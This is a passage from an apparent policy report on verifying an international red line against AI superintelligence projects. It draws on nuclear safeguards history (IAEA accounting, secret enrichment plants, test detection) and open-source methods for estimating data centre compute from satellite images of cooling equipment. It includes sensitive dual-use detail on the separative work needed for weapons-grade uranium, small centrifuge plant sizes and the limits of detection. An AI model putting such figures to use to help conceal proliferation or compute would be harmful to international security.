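P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and raw material in kilograms, and p, w and f are their fractions of uranium-235. To make 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235, leaving 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, a plant needs about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium and 4,800 SWU.

Most of that effort comes early, while there is still a lot of uranium-238 to remove. On the same assumptions, 69% of the work is done by the time the uranium is enriched to 4.5%, the level used in ordinary reactor fuel, and 98% by the time it reaches 60%. So a country with a large civilian plant has already done most of the work for a bomb, and a red line at 60% would leave little time to respond.

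### How small a centrifuge plant can be

In *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, Habib (2007) calculated what a plant would need to make 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90% each year with the P-2, a Pakistani centrifuge based on a European design. Each machine produces about 5 separative work units (SWU) a year, so the plant would need about 1,000 of them, which would use 200 kilowatts of electricity and take up about 500 square metres.

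The number of centrifuges needed depends heavily on their quality. Iran's first centrifuges averaged only 0.64 SWU a year in 2012, according to acamedia.info's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, so the same job would take about 7,500 of them. It would take 120 modern European centrifuges, which Habib puts at 40 SWU a year each.

Other sources also suggest that a centrifuge plant can be small. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow was built for about 3,000 centrifuges in some 32,000 square feet, according to Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programmes. That is about one square metre per machine, twice Habib's allowance. In a declassified paper published by the National Security Archive (2022), American analysts allowed 3 megawatts for a plant that could supply a small number of weapons, and thought centrifuges well suited to secret operation. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*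 (Milan, 2025) quotes the nuclear scholar R. Scott Kemp, who wrote that a plant making enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million.

A frontier AI cluster uses far more power than either plant. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 130 megawatts, at about 1.3 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server and cooling. That is more than 40 times as much as the plant in the declassified paper and 650 times as much as Habib's, whose 200 kilowatts would run only about 150 of the chips.

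A centrifuge plant is much smaller than the data centres needed for a bid for superintelligence, which makes it far harder to find, but its purpose is easier to recognise once someone gets inside. Uranium hexafluoride has few uses outside the nuclear industry, the percentage of uranium-235 distinguishes reactor fuel from bomb material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already has inspectors who measure it. A data centre contains no comparable substance that inspectors could test to learn what the chips are used for.

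### Why remote sensing is not enough

Satellites are good at monitoring an enrichment plant once its location is known. Habib notes that images with one-metre resolution showed the production areas at Pakistan's Kahuta plant clearly enough for analysts to estimate its scale. But an enrichment plant in a 500-square-metre building with a modest power supply looks like any other workshop. An opposition group had to reveal the location of Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, before satellites could be used to monitor it.

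Air sampling is difficult because the gas inside a centrifuge plant is below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in and very little uranium leaks out. Inspectors could collect air, water, plants and dust across a whole region, but the cost rises quickly with the area, and any affordable scheme would leave gaps.

A third possibility, which Habib examined, is to detect the magnetic field from the motors that spin the centrifuges. Measurements on a computer fan's motor agreed well with a simple model, which Habib then applied to a plant of 1,000 machines. The field weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. Beyond one or two kilometres, radio noise from lightning around the world drowns it out, and metal casings around the motors would shorten the range further. A plant ten times as large would be detectable from only about one and a half times as far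 away.

A sensor with a range of two kilometres covers about 13 square kilometres, so it would take more than 120,000 of them to cover Iran. Such a device might confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but it could not be used to search a whole country.

### How inspectors account for uranium

Since 1968, almost every country has joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Members other than the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog.

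The checks resemble a financial audit. According to Baker, each state declares its nuclear sites and how much material they hold, and the operators record everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors count and weigh containers, measure their radiation, send samples to laboratories and compare the buildings with the floor plans. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched the material. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they may have to count everything again.

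Inspectors also take swipe samples by wiping surfaces with cloths, then analyse the dust for microscopic particles of uranium. The isotopes in these particles show how far the uranium has been enriched, and sometimes where it came from. In 2003, traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran suggested that some of the country's equipment was foreign. Investigators traced the equipment to the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge technology.

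The IAEA needs a standard for how much missing material matters. It uses the significant quantity, its estimate of the amount needed for one nuclear weapon:

- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium enriched to 20% or more
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%
- 8 kg of plutonium
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

Habib's plant falls slightly short of this standard, since 25 kg of uranium-235 would be about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Baker reports that some critics think a bomb could need as little as half or even an eighth of the official amounts, in which case a smaller plant would be enough.

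For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion from a declared site. Random sampling lets inspectors reach this without checking every container. If an operator has taken material from a fraction f of the containers in a large store, n random checks will find at least one of those containers with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 90% chance of finding one takes 22 checks if a tenth of the containers are short, and about 230 if one in a hundred is. Inspectors therefore measure many containers roughly, to catch large thefts from a few of them, and a smaller random sample precisely, to catch small thefts from many.

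Inspectors also have to be quick. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), they should be able to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

All of this applies to declared sites. The original agreements gave inspectors little power to look for secret ones. In the 1990s the IAEA introduced a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more locations at 24 hours' notice and take samples almost anywhere in the country. They still need to know where to look, and Baker considers tips from national intelligence agencies irreplaceable for this.

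Intelligence and inspections complement each other well because spies can search widely but make mistakes, while inspectors can visit only a few places but produce evidence that other governments trust. In the earlier Bayesian example, a single signal raised the chance of a bid from 5% to 30%. Suppose that signal is an intelligence tip about an enrichment plant, and that swipe samples find uranium particles in 90% of real cases and 1% of innocent ones. A positive sample would then raise the chance from 30% to 97%.

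A refusal can also count against a state. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that it hasn't diverted material, even without proof that it has. In practice the agency is often patient. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether secret activities existed in 60 of the 132 countries with both kinds of agreement in force.

### What states missed, and for how long

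The best-known secret programmes came to light in very different ways.

| Programme | When work began | How outsiders learned of it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | Early 1980s | Inspectors uncovered it in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War | 10 years |
| Iran's centrifuge programme, including Natanz | By 1987 | An opposition group exposed Natanz in August 2002 | 15 years |
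| Fordow, Iran | By 2007, on Iran's own account | The American, British and French leaders announced it in September 2009 | At least 2 years |
| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | About 2001 | Israel bombed it in September 2007, and the United States published its evidence in April 2008 | 6 years |
| North Korea's enrichment plant at Yongbyon | 2009 | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists in November 2010 | 18 months |

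These are delays before the public knew, and intelligence agencies sometimes knew earlier. American, British and French officials, for example, had been following Fordow for some time before their leaders announced it. But none of the five cases was first discovered through routine inspections.

Iraq was the most serious failure. Its scientists worked in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Baker reports that the negotiators of the original agreements had assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and report them, which did not happen in Iraq. Even after the war, inspectors missed more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, which Iraq handed over only after General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected in 1995. According to exportcontrols.info, Iraq also gave up 17 tonnes of high-strength steel and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000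 centrifuges.

Satellite images may reveal little about the inside of a building, as they did at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site. Analysts had studied the site for decades, and the United States had suspected since 2002 that North Korea was trying to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009 and installed what it said were 2,000 centrifuges in an existing building. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was astonished when his hosts showed him the centrifuge hall.

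Al Kibar was a reactor for making plutonium. Reactors are harder to disguise than centrifuges because they need cooling, but Syria concealed this one's shape inside a plain building. The IAEA took until 2011, almost four years after its destruction, to conclude that it had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor. The evidence included purchases that did not fit Syria's explanations. Baker recounts that Syria said it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield hospital radiation rooms, but that the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration and Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

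### Baker's review of the record

Baker looked at agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements limiting American and Soviet (later Russian) missiles and bombers, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest monitoring system in wide use for each type has had no known major failure, but weaker earlier systems did fail.

Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while members of the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None acquired a weapon while a member, although North Korea withdrew and then built one. No country is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under comprehensive safeguards. But those safeguards repeatedly failed to detect secret sites, including in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

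American and Soviet inspectors had an easier task, because missiles and bombers can be counted. Under the later treaties, each side declared where its weapons were, and the other checked with satellites and between 10 and 28 inspections a year. Monitors lived beside a few missile factories and examined every departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Across the three treaties with extensive inspections, Baker found only one allegation of a serious secret violation. Twenty-six years after the treaty in question took effect, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned medium-range missile.

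This record is encouraging, but there have been very few known attempts to cheat the strongest systems. A system that caught three attempts out of three could still have a true miss rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Baker notes that violations that stayed secret would be missing from the record, though states that get the bomb usually want others to know. The review also focuses on missed violations, so it provides little evidence about false alarms such as the one over Iraq in 2003.

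Baker is cautiously optimistic about applying these methods to AI. States would have to develop ways to check chips without exposing commercial or military secrets, and start with a limited system they could strengthen later. Nuclear inspections also began with limited powers that were later expanded, but governments agreed to the Additional Protocol only after the shock of discovering Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

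### What the IAEA could still see in Iran

When Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June 2025, the IAEA had a detailed estimate of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) puts the total at 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had directly verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records.

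That 60% uranium contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. By the formula above, enriching enough of it to make 25 kg of 90% uranium would take only about 113 SWU, which a plant with 1,000 P-2 centrifuges could in theory supply in just over a week. A real plant would take longer, and the state would still have to build the bomb. But the time could still be short, which is why the IAEA wants to check such material every month.

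The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June. They returned to some sites later that year. By 27 February 2026, they had visited every declared facility that the attacks had not affected, except a power station that was in early construction and held no nuclear material. Iran had not let them into any of the affected sites, where most of the sensitive material had been.

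Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, and activity at Natanz and Fordow. The IAEA could not say what the activity was for. It stopped verification again after the United States and Israel renewed their attacks on 28 February. Images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and to a heavy-water plant at Khondab, but not where the uranium was. By June, the IAEA could provide no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile.

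The IAEA had lost track of Iran's centrifuges much earlier. Iran has kept inspectors out of the workshops that make and assemble them since February 2021, and it removed the monitoring cameras in June 2022. The IAEA (2025) said it would not be able to restore continuity of knowledge about the number of machines. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran had made 10% more centrifuges than it installed at declared sites between February 2021 and May 2025, it would have more than 1,300 extra advanced machines. If they perform about as well as a P-2, that is enough for a plant of the size Habib described.

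Inspectors have also never seen one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran declared the new facility, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believed it was in the Isfahan tunnels, though a senior diplomat said its location was still unknown.

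By then, Iran's uranium enriched to 60% had gone unverified for 17 months. Iran had told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the country was under threat of attack (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September, but it runs on Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5%. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access (Israel National News, 2026, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*).

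The attacks badly damaged the plants that inspectors had been monitoring, but they also interrupted the monitoring, and the outside world now knows less about Iran's uranium than it did before the first strike. A declaring state that attacked a data centre might similarly see the damage from space but lose track of the surviving chips, model parameters and researchers.

### How a nuclear test gives itself away

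A nuclear explosion releases so much energy that it is very hard to hide. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its monitoring network is already running. Baker puts the network at about 300 stations, of four kinds:

- Seismic stations record vibrations travelling through the ground, and are the main means of detecting underground tests.
- Hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans, where it can travel thousands of kilometres.
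- Infrasound stations detect pressure waves in the air that are too low for people to hear.
- Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and, at some sites, gases.

Analysts locate an explosion much as they locate an earthquake. Compression waves (P waves) travel through the ground faster than shear waves (S waves), so the gap between their arrivals at a station gives the distance to the explosion. For a nearby event, each second of the gap corresponds to about eight kilometres. With distances from three or more stations, analysts can fix the position. To find where radioactive material came from, they run a model of the winds backwards.

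Analysts distinguish explosions from earthquakes by the shape of the signal. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in every direction, which produces strong P waves and relatively weak S waves and surface waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces more shear motion, and some stations record an initial push while others record a pull. Depth also helps, because many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill. According to Allison and Herzog, the organisation that runs the monitoring network now also uses machine learning to tell the two apart, combining data from all four kinds of station.

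The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, equivalent to a thousand tonnes of TNT, anywhere in the world. In many regions it can detect much smaller ones. A common approximation for a test in hard, stable rock is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a seismic magnitude of about 4.1, which implies a yield of roughly a third of a kiloton. Its sixth, in September 2017, had a magnitude of about 6.1, which implies around 160 kilotons. These yield estimates are rough because the depth of the explosion and the type of rock also affect the magnitude. A state could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, perhaps reducing the seismic signal by a factor of 70, but excavating the cavity would be a major project.

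The network detected all six North Korean tests, as Baker notes. The seismic evidence arrived within minutes, but proof that an explosion was nuclear sometimes took much longer. Radioactive xenon from the 2006 test reached a station in Canada after about two weeks, and a station in Japan detected xenon from the 2013 test after 55 days. The network found none after the 2009 test, though North Korea had announced that test, as it did the others.

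Monitoring also worked in 1949, long before there was a network. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August. Five days later, an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive debris, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Yet American intelligence had misjudged the programme behind the test by about four years. Only days before the announcement, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

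The best-known disputed case is a flash over the southern ocean on 22 September 1979. An American Vela satellite recorded the double pulse of light typical of a nuclear explosion in the air, which occurs because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. A White House panel concluded that the signal probably did not come from a nuclear explosion, but many intelligence officials and scientists disagreed. Suspicion fell on Israel, South Africa or both. Baker describes the evidence as mixed and notes that today's network did not exist at the time.

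Even perfect detection of tests would come too late to prevent a state from building its first bomb. A state also does not always need to test. The design of the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima had never been tested in a full explosion. A red line at testing therefore fails MIRI's requirement that a rival be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing the line.

### How enrichment and testing compare

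The same five questions that apply to signatures of a bid can be put to enrichment and testing.

| Question | Enrichment | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Can the declaring state detect it? | Very likely at an inspected site. A secret plant may go unnoticed for years unless someone reveals it | Almost certainly, above about one kiloton |
| Can it tell the activity from innocent work? | Yes, if inspectors can measure the uranium, though the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel | Yes, in nearly all cases |
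| Can it attribute the activity? | Usually, since the plant is on a known state's territory | Usually, except for a test at sea such as the suspected one in 1979 |
| Does the evidence come in time? | Often, but a stock of 60% uranium may leave only weeks | No, the bomb already exists |
| Can it show the evidence to others? | Yes, if international inspectors have access | Yes, many countries record the same signals |

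Enrichment resembles a bid for superintelligence more closely than testing does, because it is a long industrial process with a legitimate civilian use, and a state can stop just short of a weapon. A nuclear test is more like the release of a superintelligent system, which everyone might notice only when it was too late to stop. AI so far has no equivalent of the swipe sample, a small and cheap piece of physical evidence that could settle an argument about what a facility has been doing.

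### Whether AI will make secret programmes harder to find

Allison and Herzog think that the advantage monitors have had over secret nuclear programmes may be shrinking. AI models could supply some of the practical know-how that once required experienced engineers, and 3D printers could make centrifuge parts without a conspicuous factory or suspicious imports. AI also helps monitors, for example by searching satellite images and trade records. But private companies constantly improve the general-purpose tools, whereas governments and international agencies have tended to improve their monitoring in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's programme.

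They put this into a simple model. P(t) stands for the ability to hide a programme at time t, D(t) for the ability to detect one, and the index P(t) − D(t) shows who has the advantage. They set P at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, in the monitors' favour. P then grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly as the technology matures, while D rises in steps. If the index becomes positive, a state that had been developing its abilities openly and legally may decide to hide a weapons programme instead.

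The shape of the curves matters. For example, if P doubled every year during its fast phase and D stayed the same, the monitors' advantage would disappear in about 16 months. Raising D by ten points would delay this by only three months.

The starting values are abstract scores that nobody has measured, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise the argument rather than as a forecast. Its assumptions are also open to dispute. They cite Montgomery's argument that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as many did with earlier equipment, but they answer that commercial AI is already so widespread that most states will have people who know how to use it. In their simulations, uncertainty grows about whether monitors would detect a secret programme. Allison and Herzog conclude that detection may no longer be enough unless governments also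 control the technologies that make such programmes easier.

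## Large data centres seen from outside

Large AI data centres are far bigger than the centrifuge plants that inspectors have missed. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, occupies 3.5 square kilometres. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that it will need as much electricity as Seattle. A project of that size would be extremely difficult to hide. Besides detecting the building, a declaring state has to learn early that it will be a data centre, and roughly how much computing it will do.

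Most of the public evidence on detecting large data centres from outside comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute whose Frontier Data Centers hub tracks the largest sites. Its analysts use commercial satellite images, permits and company documents. Intelligence agencies also have their own satellites and secret sources, so they can presumably do at least as well.

### Finding and recognising a site

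Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts usually begin with announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases rather than satellite images. These sources often narrow the search to a town or county. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

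Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that developers often hide behind obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as possible. American public records still reveal many planned sites. Data centres need backup generators in case the grid fails, and these usually burn diesel, which requires an air quality permit. The permit application gives the number and capacity of the generators, and often the address, owner and blueprints. Backup capacity is often close to the site's peak power demand, although some of the largest AI sites now have much less.

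Once analysts have a location, they look for certain features in the images. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has published a guide to them, FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*:

- Data halls are the largest buildings on the site and usually have flat, pale roofs. If a building of that size has only lorries and loading bays around it, it is probably a warehouse.
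- Substations, which bring in power from the grid, are usually open grey lots full of transformers and steel frames in the United States. In China and the Gulf they may be indoors.
- Backup generators look like rows of narrow boxes beside the halls. Gas turbines for main power are larger and have exhaust stacks.
- Cooling equipment has circular fans on top and stands on the roof or next to the halls.

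Most of these features are visible in images at 50 centimetres per pixel, though counting small fans takes 30 centimetres or better. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, can show land being cleared and buildings going up.

Cooling equipment is the most informative of the four. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air can't carry that much heat away from such a small space, so liquid takes it to machinery outside. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says that analysts often have little direct information about a site's power. They can estimate the power from the cooling equipment, then use that figure to estimate computing capacity and cost.

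### From cooling fans to chips

For example, a satellite image of one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A statistical model from Epoch AI, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, predicts a unit's capacity from its type and size. It estimates a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts for the seven towers. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

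The next step is to estimate IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw:

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead is greater than 1 because power supplies and lights also give off heat. For Google, Epoch AI assumes that the whole facility draws at most 1.2 times its IT power, so the overhead should be between 1 and 1.2. A round figure of 1.1 gives an IT power of about 191 megawatts.

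The number of chips is then

IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74).

Epoch AI uses the factor of 1.74 for chips that Nvidia does not make, such as Google's, to allow for the rest of the server, the network and other equipment. If the company has not disclosed which chips it installed, analysts assume it used the ones it had been buying about three months before the building opened. They then convert the total into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each chip can do per second.

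Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, or about 840 per megawatt, assuming a mix of four types of Google chip. At that ratio, the building with the seven towers would hold about 160,000.

Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For this building, that means 137 to 268 megawatts, or 115,000 to 225,000 H100-equivalents if the mix of chips is right. In theory, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, because operators can run the same equipment at different settings. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. This comparison slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of the same data.

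Misidentifying the equipment causes larger mistakes. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Analysts therefore compare several kinds of evidence where they can. For each building at Abilene, they had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

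Assuming the wrong chip can cause an even larger error. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's hub and its entry *Alibaba Zhangbei*, on a data centre in northern China.

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
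| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |

The estimate for Zhangbei is low because Epoch AI assumes that the site uses Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. If Alibaba had filled the same halls with the chips used at Abilene, the site would hold about 210,000 H100-equivalents instead of 32,000, and the cooling equipment could look the same. The H20 also has fast memory, which makes it better at inference than its rating suggests.

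### How much the hub covers

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when it opened in November 2025, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A year later it covered 96 sites, with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of total power, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that these sites held 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

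Data centres missing from Epoch AI's data aren't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. It says that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

Coverage of China is much worse. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that when the hub had 86 sites, only three were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to a lack of construction. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, which counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by China by mid-2024. Many of these may be small, and some may never open, but even 50 large ones would be far more than the three in the hub. Epoch AI has been trying to catch up by accepting smaller sites outside the United States, and its *AI data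 centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

Open-source methods work best in a country with online permit databases, local newspapers and executives who discuss their projects publicly. This is awkward for a red line that the United States might draw against China. China could probably learn a lot about American data centres by reading the hub, but American officials would have to rely more on their own satellites and spies to learn as much about Chinese ones.

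### Searching without a tip

FAS doubts that a state could find data centres by searching satellite images alone, because the buildings can look too generic, and it considers automated detection mostly conceptual for now. Cost is also a problem for private analysts. The cheapest high-resolution images that FAS mentions cost about $15 per square kilometre, so a single set covering all of China would cost more than $140 million. A government with its own satellites doesn't pay that price, but it still needs people or software to examine the images.

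Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program in 2025 that classifies images by whether they show a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four small sites are very few, and the paper does not give the number of large ones. If there were 20, for example, a perfect score would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from this single analysis, and that governments may be able to find smaller sites.

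Data centres will probably be harder to detect below about 5 to 10 megawatts, because large cooling towers make economic sense only above that size. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers is unusual beside such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A one-megawatt data centre can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel.

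Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. At 40% of their nominal speed, they would take about 25 weeks to do the example training run that took 25,000 H100s ten weeks. A data centre near the classifier's detection limit could therefore still train a serious model, but slowly, and the model would be well behind the current frontier.

False alarms matter as much as misses in this search. If a state ran a classifier on a million large buildings and it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false alarms. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who study the computing power behind AI, estimated that there were only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Even a real data centre might have nothing to do with AI. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

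Satellite searches are most useful for listing places to investigate. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect satellite and aerial images to help find undeclared data centres, especially if inspectors can then visit suspicious sites. Without inspectors, a state that had declared a red line would need spies or intercepted messages to narrow the list.

### Two cases where images contradicted official accounts

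As with enrichment plants, images are more reliable once analysts know where a site is. FAS tested this on two data centres.

In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and said work had begun. A Sentinel-2 satellite image from the previous day was consistent with this. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed the foundations still unfinished, and what appears to be the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. FAS allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the completion date for an initial phase.

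The Ajman images also show how little can be learned at the start. A picture from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, but nothing that suggests a data centre.

The other case was Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra ones. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. FAS says satellites could have exposed the violation too, which matters because a rival wouldn't let a foreign aircraft fly over its data centres.

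FAS also used Colossus to check power estimates. The local utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 megawatts. Later images showed a third substation of about the same size, so an analyst could infer that it would also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility confirmed this. Estimates based on the cooling equipment were much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

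These cases are encouraging for a state declaring a red line, because neither company's public account could mislead someone with good images. But both companies were building in the open. The delay at Ajman and the excess turbines at Colossus were easier to discover than a data centre built to be hidden.

### How much warning construction gives

Construction takes long enough to give a declaring state useful warning. Among the sites in Epoch AI's hub at its launch, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, including forecasts for unfinished sites. These times may be slightly short, since Epoch AI uses the earliest date by which it expects a site to have reached each milestone.

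In the earlier illustration, a state needed 16 weeks to detect a project and respond. If the state started when construction did, it would have 36 weeks to spare on a one-year project and more than three years on the slowest. Smaller sites can be built much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days (just over 17 weeks), although one to two years is more typical. The same state would have had about one week to spare with Colossus.

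However, this assumes that analysts know from the first day that they are looking at a data centre. Epoch AI usually knows because somebody has announced it. An analyst with only images would see cleared land, foundations and a large steel frame, all of which could belong to a warehouse. The substations and cooling equipment that identify a data centre appear near the end of construction. At Zhangbei, groundwork was visible in May 2024. By September 2025 the first three buildings had a connected substation and a full set of chillers, and Epoch AI judged that they were already operating. An analyst who waited for the chillers before identifying the site would have had almost no warning of the first 85 megawatts of capacity.

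Data centres also open in stages. The 25,000 H100s in the earlier example need about 33 megawatts, and a single building at Abilene has more than four times that. A rival could begin training in the first building before the rest of the site was built, so for many purposes the time to one gigawatt is an upper estimate of how much warning a state would have.

Forecasts can also overestimate how fast a site will grow. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to reach one gigawatt the following May. A year later it wasn't among the hub's five largest sites by IT power, and the fifth largest had 473 megawatts. Either the project was late or the earlier estimates were too high. A government that had planned an attack around the original date would have acted many months too soon.

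Size is also a poor sign of intent when the whole industry is growing. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of Epoch AI's data, finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site doubles every seven months, or grows about elevenfold in two years. A site that is unusually large when planned may be fairly ordinary by the time it opens, and a red line at a fixed size would soon forbid what every large developer was doing.

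### What heat adds

Ordinary satellite images show construction much better than activity. A finished data centre looks nearly the same whether its chips are busy or switched off. Thermal images, which record infrared radiation, can help because working equipment gives off heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests looking for buildings whose temperature varies little throughout the day because their chips run constantly.

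The best-known example is a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, released by SatVu, a company that sells such images. The image has a resolution of 3.5 metres, and SatVu (2025) said it clearly showed which parts of the mine were active and which were dormant. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported that the company's first satellite had taken the image before its camera failed, and that SatVu had no working replacement in orbit at the time. SatVu launched HotSat-2 in March 2026.

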